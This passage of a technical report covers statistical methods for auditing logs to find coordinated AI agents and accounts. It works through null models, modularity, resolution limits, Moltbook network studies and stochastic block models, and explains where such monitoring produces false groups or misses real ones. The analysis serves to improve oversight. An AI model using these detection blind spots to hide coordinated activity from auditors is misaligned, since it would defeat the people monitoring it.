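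Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to different requests. They looked at pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says its unrelated pairs only illustrate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

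### A null model that keeps activity and popularity

Silva and colleagues designed a null model for Twitter data that allows for busy accounts and popular items. They list every use of an item as a row with an account and an item, then shuffle the item column while keeping the account column in place. Each account remains as active and each item as popular, but the combinations are random. This is a form of the configuration model, which keeps each node's degree and rewires the links at random.

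Complete shuffles would take too much computation for every pair, so the researchers draw items from the pooled list instead. For each combination of activity levels, they generate B = 100,000 random similarities. If β of these are at least as high as the real similarity, the p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

Two pairs of accounts from a Cuban operation illustrate how activity affects similarity. Both pairs had a similarity of about 0.74 in their use of hashtags. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, which means that most random pairs with the same activity as the second pair were even more alike. The median similarity of random pairs rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten uses of hashtags to above 0.9 for accounts with 500, so no single cut-off could suit both kinds of account.

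Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that platforms had attributed to states. The data covered about 152,000 accounts, including ordinary control accounts that had posted on related topics at the same time. Only about 10,000 accounts were active enough to be scored, so the results are weak evidence about quiet accounts. For each account, the researchers combined p-values across retweets, hashtags and links, and then across all the accounts it shared items with.

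Silva and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of eight ways to combine the p-values reached a mean AUC of about 0.75. It separated a Venezuelan operation from the controls almost perfectly (1.00) and the Cuban one nearly as well (0.97), but four of the nine operations scored below 0.7. For one Iranian operation the AUC was 0.34, so the control accounts usually ranked as more suspicious than the operation's. Silva and colleagues warn that shared interests can be mistaken for coordination because the null model ignores topics and timing.

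The platforms' labels also record only which accounts belonged to an operation, not which of them worked together. A high AUC therefore does not show that the links between accounts are correct, and an audit that draws agent boundaries depends on those links.

Silva and colleagues warn that their combined scores are not calibrated p-values. In a calibrated null model, independent accounts get evenly spread p-values, so 5% of them fall below 0.05, but the products of these p-values are not evenly spread. Two p-values of 0.05 multiply to 0.0025, yet two independent, evenly spread p-values have a product that small about 1.7% of the time, rather than 0.25%. The distortion grows with the number of partners, so an account with 20 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 for each gets a score below one in a million. The signals also overlap, as when one post contains both a hashtag and a link.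 The scores can rank accounts for investigation, but a provider should not present them as the probability of a false alarm.

### Did states coordinate their operations?

In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) mapped retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between operations, using Twitter's archive of 84,262 accounts that it had linked to states. They reported deliberate cooperation among thirteen states. Besides counting interactions, they found that most states' contact with other operations peaked at a different time from activity within their own operations, which suggested a separate effort. Accounts from the Cuban and Venezuelan operations also promoted the same named teams, whose leaders identified themselves in their profiles.

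But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed all contact between state-backed accounts was coordinated, and they recommend comparing the patterns with ordinary self-promotion. Their other case study, on Russia and Iran, shows why this comparison is needed. Nearly 97% of the contact consisted of retweets of Russian accounts, and one of the central accounts posed as a page for Tennessee Republicans. An Iranian operator could have retweeted it without knowing who ran it.

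Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added the missing comparison, using ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics in the same period. For retweets and replies, they scored each account's contact with another state as

(share of the account's retweets or replies that go to that state) × (retweets or replies to that state ÷ posts by that state)

An account that sends five of its ten retweets to a state with 100 posts scores 0.025. One that sends five of its 1,000 retweets to a state with 100,000 posts scores 100,000 times less. The researchers also compared the accounts' hashtags, links, retweets and wording. They then tested whether scores between two states' operations tended to be higher than scores between the matching control accounts.

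None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. Contact between the Qatari operation and the joint Egyptian and Emirati one, which had looked suspicious in the combined data, had p-values of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Pantè and colleagues do not list Cuba and Venezuela as a potentially coordinated pair.

This removes much of the statistical support for the earlier claim, but does not prove that the states acted separately. Pantè and colleagues had controls for only some operations, and admit that choosing those controls by hashtag may have made the comparison too broad or too narrow. Their tests also compare whole operations, which could hide a small group. The Cuban and Venezuelan case, for example, involved 56 of 526 Cuban accounts and 62 of 2,261 Venezuelan ones.

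### What a null model has to keep, and the cost

A null model has to keep every innocent source of similarity, or a test will count that source as evidence of coordination. In an AI log, these sources are activity, popular items, working hours, events, the model, the system prompt, the software and the subject of each request. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated AI agents, warns that spontaneous joint activity can look the same as organized activity in such records.

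The drawback is that accounts run by a real agent share these things too. In the invented log, A and B are one operator's accounts, while D and E belong to strangers who use the same scheduling app. Shuffling the account names across all twelve records gave p-values of 0.028 for A and B and 0.042 for D and E. If the analyst also holds the model fixed, names are shuffled only among records that used the same model. A and B are the only accounts on the large model, so their six records can be divided between them in only 20 ways, and 8 of these give three coincidences. Their p-value rises to 0.40, and the test no longer flags the real agent. D and E share the small model with C and F, and their p-value barely changes, at 4/90 or 0.044, so the test still flags the two strangers.

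If the log recorded which accounts used the scheduling app, the analyst could shuffle names only among those accounts, and the p-value for D and E would rise to 0.67. But doing the same for the private software behind A and B would clear them too, even though only one operator uses that software, whereas many unrelated people could have installed the app. Restricting the shuffle to accounts that share a feature does little harm when thousands of unrelated accounts have it, because they provide a fair comparison, but it leaves no comparison when only the suspected accounts have it.

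A null model can also hide coordination if the data used to build it includes coordinated activity. Silva and colleagues note that coordinated accounts may have helped to make an item popular. In the extreme case, where every account in a log belongs to one operation and posts only the same link, shuffling the links changes nothing and every pair of accounts gets a p-value of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, because they measured their baseline on answers from language models, which may have included some of the uniformity they were testing for.

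Comparing the suspected group with similar accounts outside it reduces this problem, if the auditor can find such accounts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) warns that a single null model combining several sources of chance could make real coordination look like chance, so it examines separate null models to see how each affects the conclusion. An auditor of the invented log could report both that the timing of A and B matches more often than that of two random accounts and that the log has no other users of the large model to compare them with.

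## Why grouping methods find communities in random networks

A common way to divide a network into groups is to score each possible partition and search for the one that scores highest. The most popular score is modularity, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, review what mathematicians have proved about modularity and note that widely used algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden rely on it. This is a problem for audits because random networks also have a highest-scoring partition, and it can score as high as the partitions that researchers report as communities.

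### Calculating modularity

Modularity is the share of links that lie inside groups minus the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (K/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. Here m is the number of links in the network, L is the number of links inside the group, and K is the sum of its members' degrees. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second term comes from the configuration model, which keeps only the degrees. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2m ends, and the group's members hold a fraction K/2m of them. If we joined the ends at random, a link would have both ends in the group with probability about (K/2m)².

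The invented log of six accounts gave four links: A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E. Its natural partition scores 0.375:

| Group | L/m | (K/2m)² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 3/4 | (6/8)² = 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| {D, E} | 1/4 | (2/8)² = 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| {F} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Putting all six accounts in one group gives a modularity of 0, and no partition can reach 1. Only A and B in this log belonged to the same operator, so C should be in its own group, but moving it there lowers the score to 0.125. Modularity depends only on the links, and C has as many links as A and B do.

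### Why the best partition scores well

Suppose six accounts belong to people spread evenly around the globe, and each person's working hours overlap only with those of the nearest person on either side. Linking accounts with overlapping hours forms a ring, A–B–C–D–E–F–A. Every account is in the same position, so the ring has no communities. But splitting it into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} keeps four of the six links inside groups. We would expect half by chance, so the modularity Q is 4/6 − 1/2, or about 0.17.

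If we instead assign each account to one of two groups by coin toss, the average score is about −0.08. McDiarmid and Skerman show that such random partitions score below zero on average in any network that has links. They warn that comparing random partitions with one found by searching is therefore likely to give a false positive.

The search can choose among 203 partitions for six accounts and about 52 trillion for 20. In a random network, a partition chosen before the links exist will score close to zero, because nothing connects the links to the groups. But the search runs after the links exist, so it can fit the groups to them. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, compares this to data dredging, in which a researcher tries many patterns and then judges the best one as if it were the only one tried. The chance term in the formula accounts for random links but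 not for the search's choice among so many partitions.

McDiarmid and Skerman describe a simple procedure that shows how the score rises:

1. Split the nodes of a random network into two equal halves without looking at the links.
2. Keep a third of each half fixed, and pair up the remaining nodes, one from each half.
3. For each pair, count the links to the fixed nodes, and swap the two nodes if that would put more of these links inside the halves.

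A node's links rarely divide evenly between the two halves, and the swaps exploit this imbalance. As a share of the node's links, the imbalance tends to be largest when the node has few links, just as seven heads in ten coin tosses is unremarkable but 70 in 100 is extremely rare. The typical share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of links per node, and so does the best modularity of a random network.

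### How high random networks score

In *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs and complex networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed mathematically and in simulations that random networks have modularity, including scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. They argued that any test of whether a network's modularity is significant must account for this.

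Two years later, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to estimate how high the best partition scores. Their estimate is for a random network of N nodes in which every pair has the same probability p of a link:

Q ≈ 0.97 · √( (1 − p) / (pN) )

The product pN is the mean degree. In a network of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 10, p is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.97 × √0.0999, or about 0.31. With a mean degree of 100, p is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.97 × √0.0099, or about 0.097. A score of 0.3 would therefore be about what chance would produce in the sparser network, but far above chance in the denser one.

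This was an estimate rather than a proof, and Guimerà and colleagues had earlier conjectured a faster decline, which would give about 0.22 and 0.05 in the two cases. In *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2019) proved that the best score in large random networks almost certainly lies between two fixed multiples of 1/√(mean degree), as long as the mean degree is at least 1 and the network is not nearly complete. This confirms Reichardt and Bornholdt's rate and refutes the faster one.

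The proof does not give a precise value, though. In 2025, Rybarczyk and Sulkowska proved an upper limit of 3.06/√(mean degree), but at a mean degree of 10 this is 0.97, which excludes almost nothing. An auditor who wants a usable number still needs the estimate or a simulation.

When the mean degree is 1 or less, the highest modularity of a large random network approaches 1. Such a network consists mostly of small fragments, and treating each fragment as a group leaves no links between groups. An analyst can easily inflate modularity by accident by requiring more similarity before drawing a link. This leaves fewer links, and modularity then tends to rise even if the remaining links are coincidences.

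Scores are also high when every node has exactly three links. A large random network of this kind almost always contains a loop that passes through every node once, and this loop uses two thirds of the links. If we cut the loop into many long stretches and treat each stretch as a group, nearly all of the loop's links lie inside groups. The share of links expected inside groups by chance falls towards zero as the number of groups grows. The partition therefore scores about 2/3 or more, although the network has no communities.

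Peixoto generated 5,000 random networks, each with 1,000 nodes that all have five links. Random partitions into 15 groups score close to zero, and the best partitions score much higher. In one network, the best partition also has 15 groups. When the nodes are listed group by group, the table of links shows 15 clear blocks, although nothing in how Peixoto generated the network corresponds to them.

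Peixoto also maximized modularity on 263 real networks and on randomized versions of them with the same degrees. The number of groups found in a randomized version was strongly correlated with the number found in the original. An audit's count of groups may therefore be a poor guide to how many there really are.

Peixoto concludes that researchers should stop using modularity maximization to draw conclusions about communities, while McDiarmid and Skerman mention its empirical success in finding them. These views are compatible, because a method can find communities where they exist and also report them where they don't. But an auditor does not know in advance whether the network built from a log contains real communities.

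### Many different partitions score almost equally well

The ring of six accounts has five best partitions, each scoring 1/6. Three split it into halves and two split it into pairs. An algorithm that returns a single partition would have to pick one of them arbitrarily.

According to Peixoto's summary, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2010) found that very different partitions of the same network often have similar modularity. The partition with the highest score may therefore rank first because of accidental details of the data, and it may represent the other high-scoring partitions poorly.

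McDiarmid and Skerman report that deleting a link from a network with m links changes the best score by less than 2/m, which is 0.0002 for 10,000 links. The groups can change much more. In one of their examples, two clusters joined by a single link form one group if they are small relative to the network (an effect of the resolution limit), but they form two groups without that link. If the clusters were the accounts of two operators, one coincidental link in the log could lead the audit to report one agent instead of two.

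An auditor could collect many high-scoring partitions and report only the accounts that stay together in nearly all of them. On the ring, any two neighbours share a group in three of the five best partitions, so the auditor would correctly report no groups. This precaution removes arbitrary groups, but some accidental ones would remain. If a few accounts are densely linked by chance, every good partition may keep them together.

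### Comparing the score with rewired networks

The usual remedy is to run the same search on random networks with the same degrees. To make one, the analyst picks two links at random, such as A–B and D–E, and exchanges their ends to get A–E and D–B. Every account keeps its degree. After many exchanges, little remains of the original groups. The analyst makes perhaps 1,000 rewired networks, finds the best partition of each, and calculates a z-score:

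z = (Q − μ) / σ

Here Q is the real network's best score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewired networks' best scores. Comparing with rewired networks is much better than comparing with random partitions, because the search raises the rewired networks' scores too.

One problem with the z-score is that it depends on the size of the network as well as the strength of the groups. In a large network, a single link barely changes the best score, so the scores of the rewired networks lie very close together. If their average is 0.31 and their standard deviation is 0.001, a real network that scores 0.32 has a z-score of 10, although the difference is trivial. Z-scores from logs of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

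Converting a z-score into a p-value usually means assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but the best scores from a search may not. The analyst can avoid this assumption by counting how many rewired networks score at least as high as the real one. But with 100 rewired networks, the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.01.

The comparison also depends on the algorithm, because no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best partition of a large network in a reasonable time. We can only compare the best partitions the algorithm found, and if it works better on one kind of network than on another, the comparison is biased. Reichardt and Bornholdt warned of this bias and offered their formula partly as a standard that does not depend on the algorithm.

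Rewiring can also be the wrong comparison for a network made from a log. Suppose 300 accounts each opened one obscure website, and 100 sites happened to get three visitors each. Linking accounts that opened the same site gives 100 separate triangles, with a modularity of 0.99. Rewiring turns most of the triangles into long loops, whose best modularity is about 0.88. The original network therefore seems far more grouped than chance would allow, even if the visitors have no connection with one another.

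The null model that Silva and colleagues used on Twitter data avoids this mistake by shuffling the sites among the accounts before drawing links. Every shuffle then produces 100 triangles and a score of 0.99, so the real score is no longer surprising. The problem is probably common, since projection creates a triangle whenever three or more users share an item. Peixoto (2021) notes in *Significant community structure via statistical tests?* that extra triangles can raise modularity without any real communities.

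### A correct test with seven false groups

Even when the null model is suitable, a significant score does not validate the groups. Peixoto shows this with a random network in which extra links connect six nodes all to one another. Such a group, called a clique, would be very unlikely to arise by chance in this network. The network's best partition scored significantly higher than the best partitions of random networks with the same numbers of nodes and links (p = 0.002). The test therefore correctly rejected the hypothesis that the whole network was random.

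But the best partition contained eight groups. One roughly matched the planted clique, and the other seven came from the random part of the network. The p-value applies to the whole network's score, and one real group was enough to make that score significant. A stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link depends only on the groups of the two nodes, recovered the clique exactly and put the other nodes in one group.

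An audit that described all eight groups as "significant at p = 0.002" would be wrong about seven of them. The seven-to-one ratio is specific to this example, but auditors should expect similar cases. If a log contains one operator with a few closely coordinated accounts and thousands of unrelated customers, the same test could give a very low p-value even though most of the reported groups are accidental.

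### What the Moltbook studies found

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, linked AI agents on Moltbook that replied to each other during the site's first three and a half days. The Louvain algorithm divided the resulting network of 5,981 agents and 63,246 links into 14 communities, with a modularity of 0.303. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a modularity of 0.352 in a smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, which they interpret as fairly weak division into communities.

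Neither study compares its modularity with that of random networks, but Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a rough estimate for them. For a random network as dense as Holtz's, the estimate is 0.21, so the real network's score is clearly higher. For one as dense as Ting and colleagues', the estimate is 0.47 based on their reported mean degree of 4.164, or 0.33 if that degree counts links in one direction only. Their communities may therefore be no stronger than those in a random network. The estimates are rough because the formula does not account for a few Moltbook agents having far more links than the rest. Still, McDiarmid and Skerman suggest that researchers should at least require a score above that of a typical random network with the same density before calling a partition significant.

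In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) show how much the score depends on the analyst's choices. Using the same twelve days of data throughout, they linked agents that had posted in the same submolt (Moltbook's name for a topic forum) and separately linked agents to those whose posts they had commented on.

| Network | Communities | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared submolts, 100 best-connected agents | 5 | 0.39 |
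| Shared submolts, without submolts of more than 100 members | 99 | 0.90 |
| Shared submolts, strongest tenth of links | 79 | 0.65* |
| Comments | 56 | 0.30* |

*Calculated with the chance term doubled, which favours smaller groups, so not directly comparable with the first two.

The high score of 0.90 has the same weakness as the 100 triangles. Agents are linked if they posted in the same submolt, and 88% of them posted in only one. Once the large submolts are removed, many of the communities are probably just the members of small ones. At the other extreme, one of the 79 communities in the third network contains 7,291 of the 9,999 agents. Price and colleagues doubled the chance term because the standard formula produced a few very large communities, and they recommend that future studies test other settings.

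Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, divided one network of 22,021 agents with two algorithms and got 18 communities from one and 109 from the other. They interpret these as broad and fine levels of a hierarchy, and write of "clear community boundaries". Such a hierarchy may exist, but different algorithms can also disagree on a network without one. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call community detection ill-defined because there is no universal definition of a community. Li and colleagues compared how often links form triangles in their network and in a random one, but this comparison did not test whether the communities were real.

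*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares the modularity of a reply network of 17,417 agents with that of rewired networks. The rewiring kept each agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing links. Hou and Ji report that the real network's modularity was "substantially higher" and that its communities were more equal in size. This is good evidence that link counts alone do not explain who replies to whom, but as the planted clique shows, it does not establish that any particular community is real.

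Finding a community also does not show that its members act together. Holtz warns that many independent agents reacting to the same prominent posts can look like social interaction. Price and colleagues found that half of the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes. Agents that visit at the same time are likely to see the same posts, so replies could form communities based only on when the agents visited. An audit could make a fairer comparison by exchanging replies only between posts from the same hour.

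Shared instructions can also change what agents do across the whole site at once. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 40 days of Moltbook data and found that several large shifts in activity came after changes to the site's instructions, including a redesign in March that halved the number of daily posts. Even posting in the same submolt is weak evidence of a common interest, because 92.5% of submolts contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

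The most promising group for an audit is one that Price and colleagues found among the 100 best-connected agents. Its 14 accounts all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano (XNO) under names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. The names and posts make a joint campaign plausible. But the links show only that these accounts posted in the same few submolts, which would also happen if 14 enthusiasts had each independently set up an agent to promote Nano.

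## Why real small groups vanish in large networks

Maximizing modularity can also hide real groups. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) showed that the highest-scoring partition can merge two densely linked groups that share only a single link if both are small compared with the whole network. The size below which this happens is called the resolution limit. In a log with many millions of links, that limit can be far larger than the groups an auditor is looking for.

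### When merging raises the score

Each group contributes L/m − (K/2m)² to modularity, where m is the number of links in the whole network, L the number inside the group, and K the sum of its members' degrees.

Suppose two groups have degree sums K₁ and K₂, and x links run between them. Merging the groups puts those x links inside a group, which adds x/m to the score. But it also replaces K₁² + K₂² in the chance term with (K₁ + K₂)², which subtracts K₁K₂/2m². The change in modularity is therefore

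ΔQ = x/m − K₁K₂/(2m²)

Merging two groups raises the score whenever x, the number of links between them, is larger than K₁K₂/(2m), the number expected by chance. This expected number shrinks if the rest of the network grows while the groups stay the same. Once it falls below one, a single link between the groups is enough for merging to raise the score.

To find the threshold, take two equal groups with L internal links each, one link to each other, and one link each to the rest of the network. Every internal link adds two to the degree sum, so K = 2L + 2. Merging raises the score if (2L + 2)²/(2m) < 1, or

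L < √(m/2) − 1

The threshold grows with the square root of the number of links in the network, so in a network with 100 times as many links, a group needs about ten times as many internal links to stay separate. Groups with more links between them can merge at much larger sizes. In the extreme case Fortunato and Barthélemy describe, groups can merge even when each holds almost a quarter of all the links in the network.

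### The ring of cliques

Fortunato and Barthélemy imagine a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups of five nodes all linked to each other. One link connects each clique to the next. Each clique has 10 internal links and a degree sum of 22, and the whole network has 330 links.

| Partition | Share of links inside groups | Share expected by chance | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 separate cliques | 300/330 = 0.909 | 30 × (22/660)² = 0.033 | 0.876 |
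| 15 pairs of neighbours | 315/330 = 0.955 | 15 × (44/660)² = 0.067 | 0.888 |

The pairs score higher, although every one of them is wrong.

The same comparison works for n cliques of s nodes each. A clique then has a degree sum of K = s(s − 1) + 2, and the network has nK/2 links. By chance we would expect K²/(2m) = K/n links between two neighbouring cliques, and there is exactly one. Separate cliques therefore score higher than pairs only if

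s(s − 1) + 2 > n

For cliques of five nodes, the left side is 22, so the cliques stay separate in a ring of 20 but merge in a ring of 30, even though the cliques are identical in both. The merged groups grow as the ring gets longer. In *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues (2009) ran a standard modularity algorithm on a ring of 1,000 five-node cliques and got 108 groups, with about nine cliques in each.

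Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, give an example in which adding nodes to a network makes separate groups merge. Four groups of ten nodes score best as four communities, but once a clique of 60 nodes is attached by a single link, they score better as one. In an audit, whether two operators appear as one agent could likewise depend on how many unrelated customers were active, or on whether the auditor analyses a day of the log or a month.

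### A log with 100 million links

In a network with 100 million links, √(m/2) is about 7,100, so the threshold is on the order of 10,000 links. A group of 20 sessions, all linked to one another, has only 190 links. Such a group would need about 120 sessions to stay separate from another like it.

By chance, we would expect 382²/(200 million), or about 0.0007, links between two such groups of 20, so a single link is about 1,400 times the expected number. But a log with 10,000 groups of this size has about 50 million pairs of groups, and randomly rewiring the log would join about 36,000 of those pairs. Modularity compares each pair with its own expected number of links and does not account for the number of pairs, so a single chance link can look like strong evidence of a connection.

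A group with no outside links won't be merged with others, but few groups in a log will be that isolated if being active in the same busy minute or using the same popular tool is enough to link two agents.

The problem also affects much smaller networks. The Moltbook reply network that Holtz divided into 14 communities has 63,246 links, which gives a threshold of about 177 links, so even a fully linked group of 19 agents could disappear into a larger one. Other researchers had found 1,684 communities in Amazon's product recommendation network, which had about 2.5 million links. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95% of these communities were small enough to be combinations of smaller ones.

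### Links with weights

Many audits would give each link a weight, such as a similarity score. The derivation stays the same, with sums of weights in place of numbers of links. If W is the total weight in the network and ε is the weight of the link between two groups, Berry and colleagues show that a group can vanish when its internal weight is below

√(Wε/2) − ε

Weak links between groups therefore lower the threshold. If nearly all of the 100 million links have a weight of 1 but the two groups of 20 sessions share a link of weight 0.01, the threshold falls from about 7,100 to 707, still well above 190. To keep the two groups apart, their shared link would have to weigh less than about 0.0007. Kumpula and colleagues conclude that weights alone do not solve the problem.

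Berry and colleagues instead recalculate the weights from the network's shape. A link gains weight if many of the links around it form triangles or four-sided loops with it, and loses weight otherwise. On the ring of 1,000 cliques, one round of reweighting raised the number of groups found from 108 to 263, and five rounds recovered all 1,000. But in networks built from logs, reweighting would also strengthen accidental triangles among strangers who use the same tool.

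### Why no single setting works

The usual adjustment is a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies the chance term:

Q = Σ [ L/m − γ(K/2m)² ]

Two groups then merge only if the number of links between them exceeds γ times the number expected by chance. Raising γ gives smaller groups, but the size below which groups can merge falls only with the square root of γ. In the log with 100 million links, doubling the chance term (γ = 2), as Price and colleagues did for two Moltbook networks, would lower that size from about 7,100 links to 5,000. Separating the two groups of 20 sessions would take a γ of about 1,370.

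Such a high setting breaks up large groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, analysed a large group whose members link at random and which so has no real subgroups. Cutting the group in half at random would leave half of its links running between the halves, but a search can find a cut that leaves fewer.

Suppose the same log contains a group of 20,000 accounts with about 100 links each, or a million links in total. By the estimate Lancichinetti and Fortunato use, the best cut into two halves leaves about 42% of these links, or 420,000, between the halves. The number expected by chance is 5,000, so the group stays whole only if γ is below about 85. The small groups stay separate only if γ is above 1,370, so every setting merges the small groups, splits the large one, or does both.

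The conflict also arises in small networks. One of Lancichinetti and Fortunato's example networks has two cliques of 13 nodes and one random group with an average of 100 links per node. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, no setting finds all three groups.

The researchers also tested artificial networks of 10,000 and 50,000 nodes, in which they had planted groups of 10 to 1,000 nodes. At every setting, merging and splitting groups misplaced at least 10% of the nodes, even though the groups were well separated. The partitions they found had higher modularity than the planted ones, so a better search algorithm would not have helped.

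Other scores avoid some of these errors. In *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) compare the density of links with a fixed number instead of with a random network. Two groups merge if the share of possible links between them that exist exceeds that number. Merging therefore no longer depends on network size, and they prove that the best partition stays the best when one analyses only some of its groups.

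But someone still has to choose the number, and they don't say how. Two groups of 20 accounts joined by one link have 1 of 400 possible links between them, a density of 0.0025. A loose group of 200,000 accounts with 100 links each has an internal density of only 0.0005. Any number high enough to separate the two small groups will also split the large one. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that this method also failed on their networks with very unequal groups.

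Infomap, a method that looks for groups where a random walker on the network would linger, did much better in those tests. *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) calculates that Infomap's resolution limit depends on the number of links between groups rather than on the total number of links, so the limit is orders of magnitude smaller in practice. On real networks, however, *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) found that both Infomap and modularity tend to return substantially more groups than other methods, which may mean that some of the groups are accidental.

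### Searching at many scales, inside groups, or locally

An auditor can run the search at many values of γ and combine the results. In *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks*, Jeub, Sporns and Fortunato (2017) count how often two nodes land in the same group and test whether that exceeds what chance would produce. This can work even if every run uses the standard setting, because different runs merge a small group with different neighbours while its members stay together. With 250 such runs on networks of 1,000 nodes, the method recovered the planted groups almost perfectly. It also found no groups when at least 80% of each node's links led outside its planted group.

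In almost all cases, however, the method also produced spurious levels between the whole network and the true groups. An audit could present each of these levels as a larger agent made up of smaller ones. The result also depended on the null model. With one of the two that Jeub and colleagues tried, the method kept splitting after it reached the true groups.

Another remedy is to take each group out of the network and search inside it. Fortunato and Barthélemy did this with five real networks and found many more groups, such as 70 instead of 11 in an electronic circuit and 21 instead of 10 in a social network. They warned that the extra groups might not be real, since the second search ignores all links to the rest of the network. This search will also find groups inside a random network.

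*Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (Ruan and Zhang, 2007) therefore splits a group only if the split has a modularity of at least 0.3 and scores well above splits of rewired versions of the group. This method found only 43 groups in the circuit and 9 in the social network, and the paper concluded that the search without these tests had probably split the networks into too many groups.

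Ruan and Zhang also used a network of 115 American college football teams, in which teams are linked if they played each other and the known groups are the conferences. Maximizing modularity gave eight groups, three of which combined two conferences each. Ruan and Zhang's method recovered all eleven conferences exactly, although this partition had a lower modularity (0.596 compared with 0.608).

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test still splits about one in twenty groups that have no real subgroups. A split can also be statistically significant because one piece is a real subgroup, even if the other pieces are accidental, as in Peixoto's example of the planted clique. Searching inside groups also cannot repair a large group that the original search has already broken up. Lancichinetti and Fortunato point out that an auditor would have to split some groups and join others without knowing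 which.

A local search starts from one account instead of dividing the whole network. It repeatedly adds the neighbour that most improves the group's own score, and stops when no change helps. Fortunato and Hric favour this approach because events in one part of a network should not alter groups elsewhere, and because a score without a network-wide comparison usually avoids severe resolution problems. Lancichinetti and Fortunato conjecture that local methods could also avoid merging and splitting groups more easily. In *Local resolution-limit-free Potts model for community detection*, Ronhovde and Nussinov (2008) ran a method with a local score on artificial networks with over a billion links, so size need not be an obstacle.

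The drawback is again a larger number of candidates. Searching from each of a million accounts can return up to a million overlapping groups, including groups around accounts that belong to no agent, and the auditor has to test them all.

### A merged group is also a false boundary

The resolution limit can cause audits to miss agents and also to group sessions that don't belong together. If an audit reports two unrelated groups of 20 sessions as one agent, it wrongly links 400 of the 780 pairs of sessions in the merged group.

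Some merged groups reflect a real relationship. In a network of yeast proteins, modularity put three RNA polymerase enzymes into one group, and Ruan and Zhang's method separated them. The larger group was meaningful because the enzymes share several components, but it was not a single enzyme. Two AI agents that use the same outside service could be related in a similar way without pursuing the same outcome.

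Ruan and Zhang propose a test to distinguish related groups from groups that merged only because they are small. They call two groups associated if a rewired network would have at least as many links between them less than 1% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for their networks, which have a few thousand links. But in the log with 100 million links, a rewired network would have any link between two given groups of 20 sessions only about 0.07% of the time, so a single coincidental link would pass the test.

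Suppose one of those groups tests stolen passwords, the other processes invoices for an accounting firm, and they are linked because two sessions happened to call the same tool in the same minute. The audit would report one agent with 40 sessions that has both stolen passwords and access to company accounts. Investigators might then look for a fraud that nobody planned, and the accounting firm could lose its access because of what the password-testing group did.

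## Methods that report a group only when it shortens the description of the data

An analyst can start from a model of how groups might have produced the network, instead of scoring partitions, and test whether the data support having groups at all. Each extra group adds to the description of the data, because the analyst must also state which accounts belong to it. If stating the groups adds more length than it removes from the description of the links, the method puts every account in one group, and the audit has no groups to report.

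### The stochastic block model

A stochastic block model assigns a probability to each pair of groups and links their members independently with that probability. Given the groups b and the probabilities p, the probability of the whole network A is

P(A | p, b) = Π p^a · (1 − p)^(1 − a)

The product runs over all pairs of accounts. For each pair, a is 1 if the two are linked and 0 if not, and p is the probability for their groups.

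Eight accounts, for example, might form two cliques of four joined by a single link. All 12 pairs inside the cliques are then linked, as is one of the 16 pairs between them. If the model has two groups, with a link probability of 0.8 within groups and 0.1 between them, it produces this exact network with probability 0.8¹² × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁵, or about 1 in 700. With a single group, the best-fitting link probability is 13/28 for every pair, and the probability of the network falls to about 1 in 250 million.

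But this comparison always favours more groups. If every account has its own group, we can set the probability of a link to 1 for each linked pair and 0 for every other pair, and the model then produces the network with certainty only because it has copied the data.

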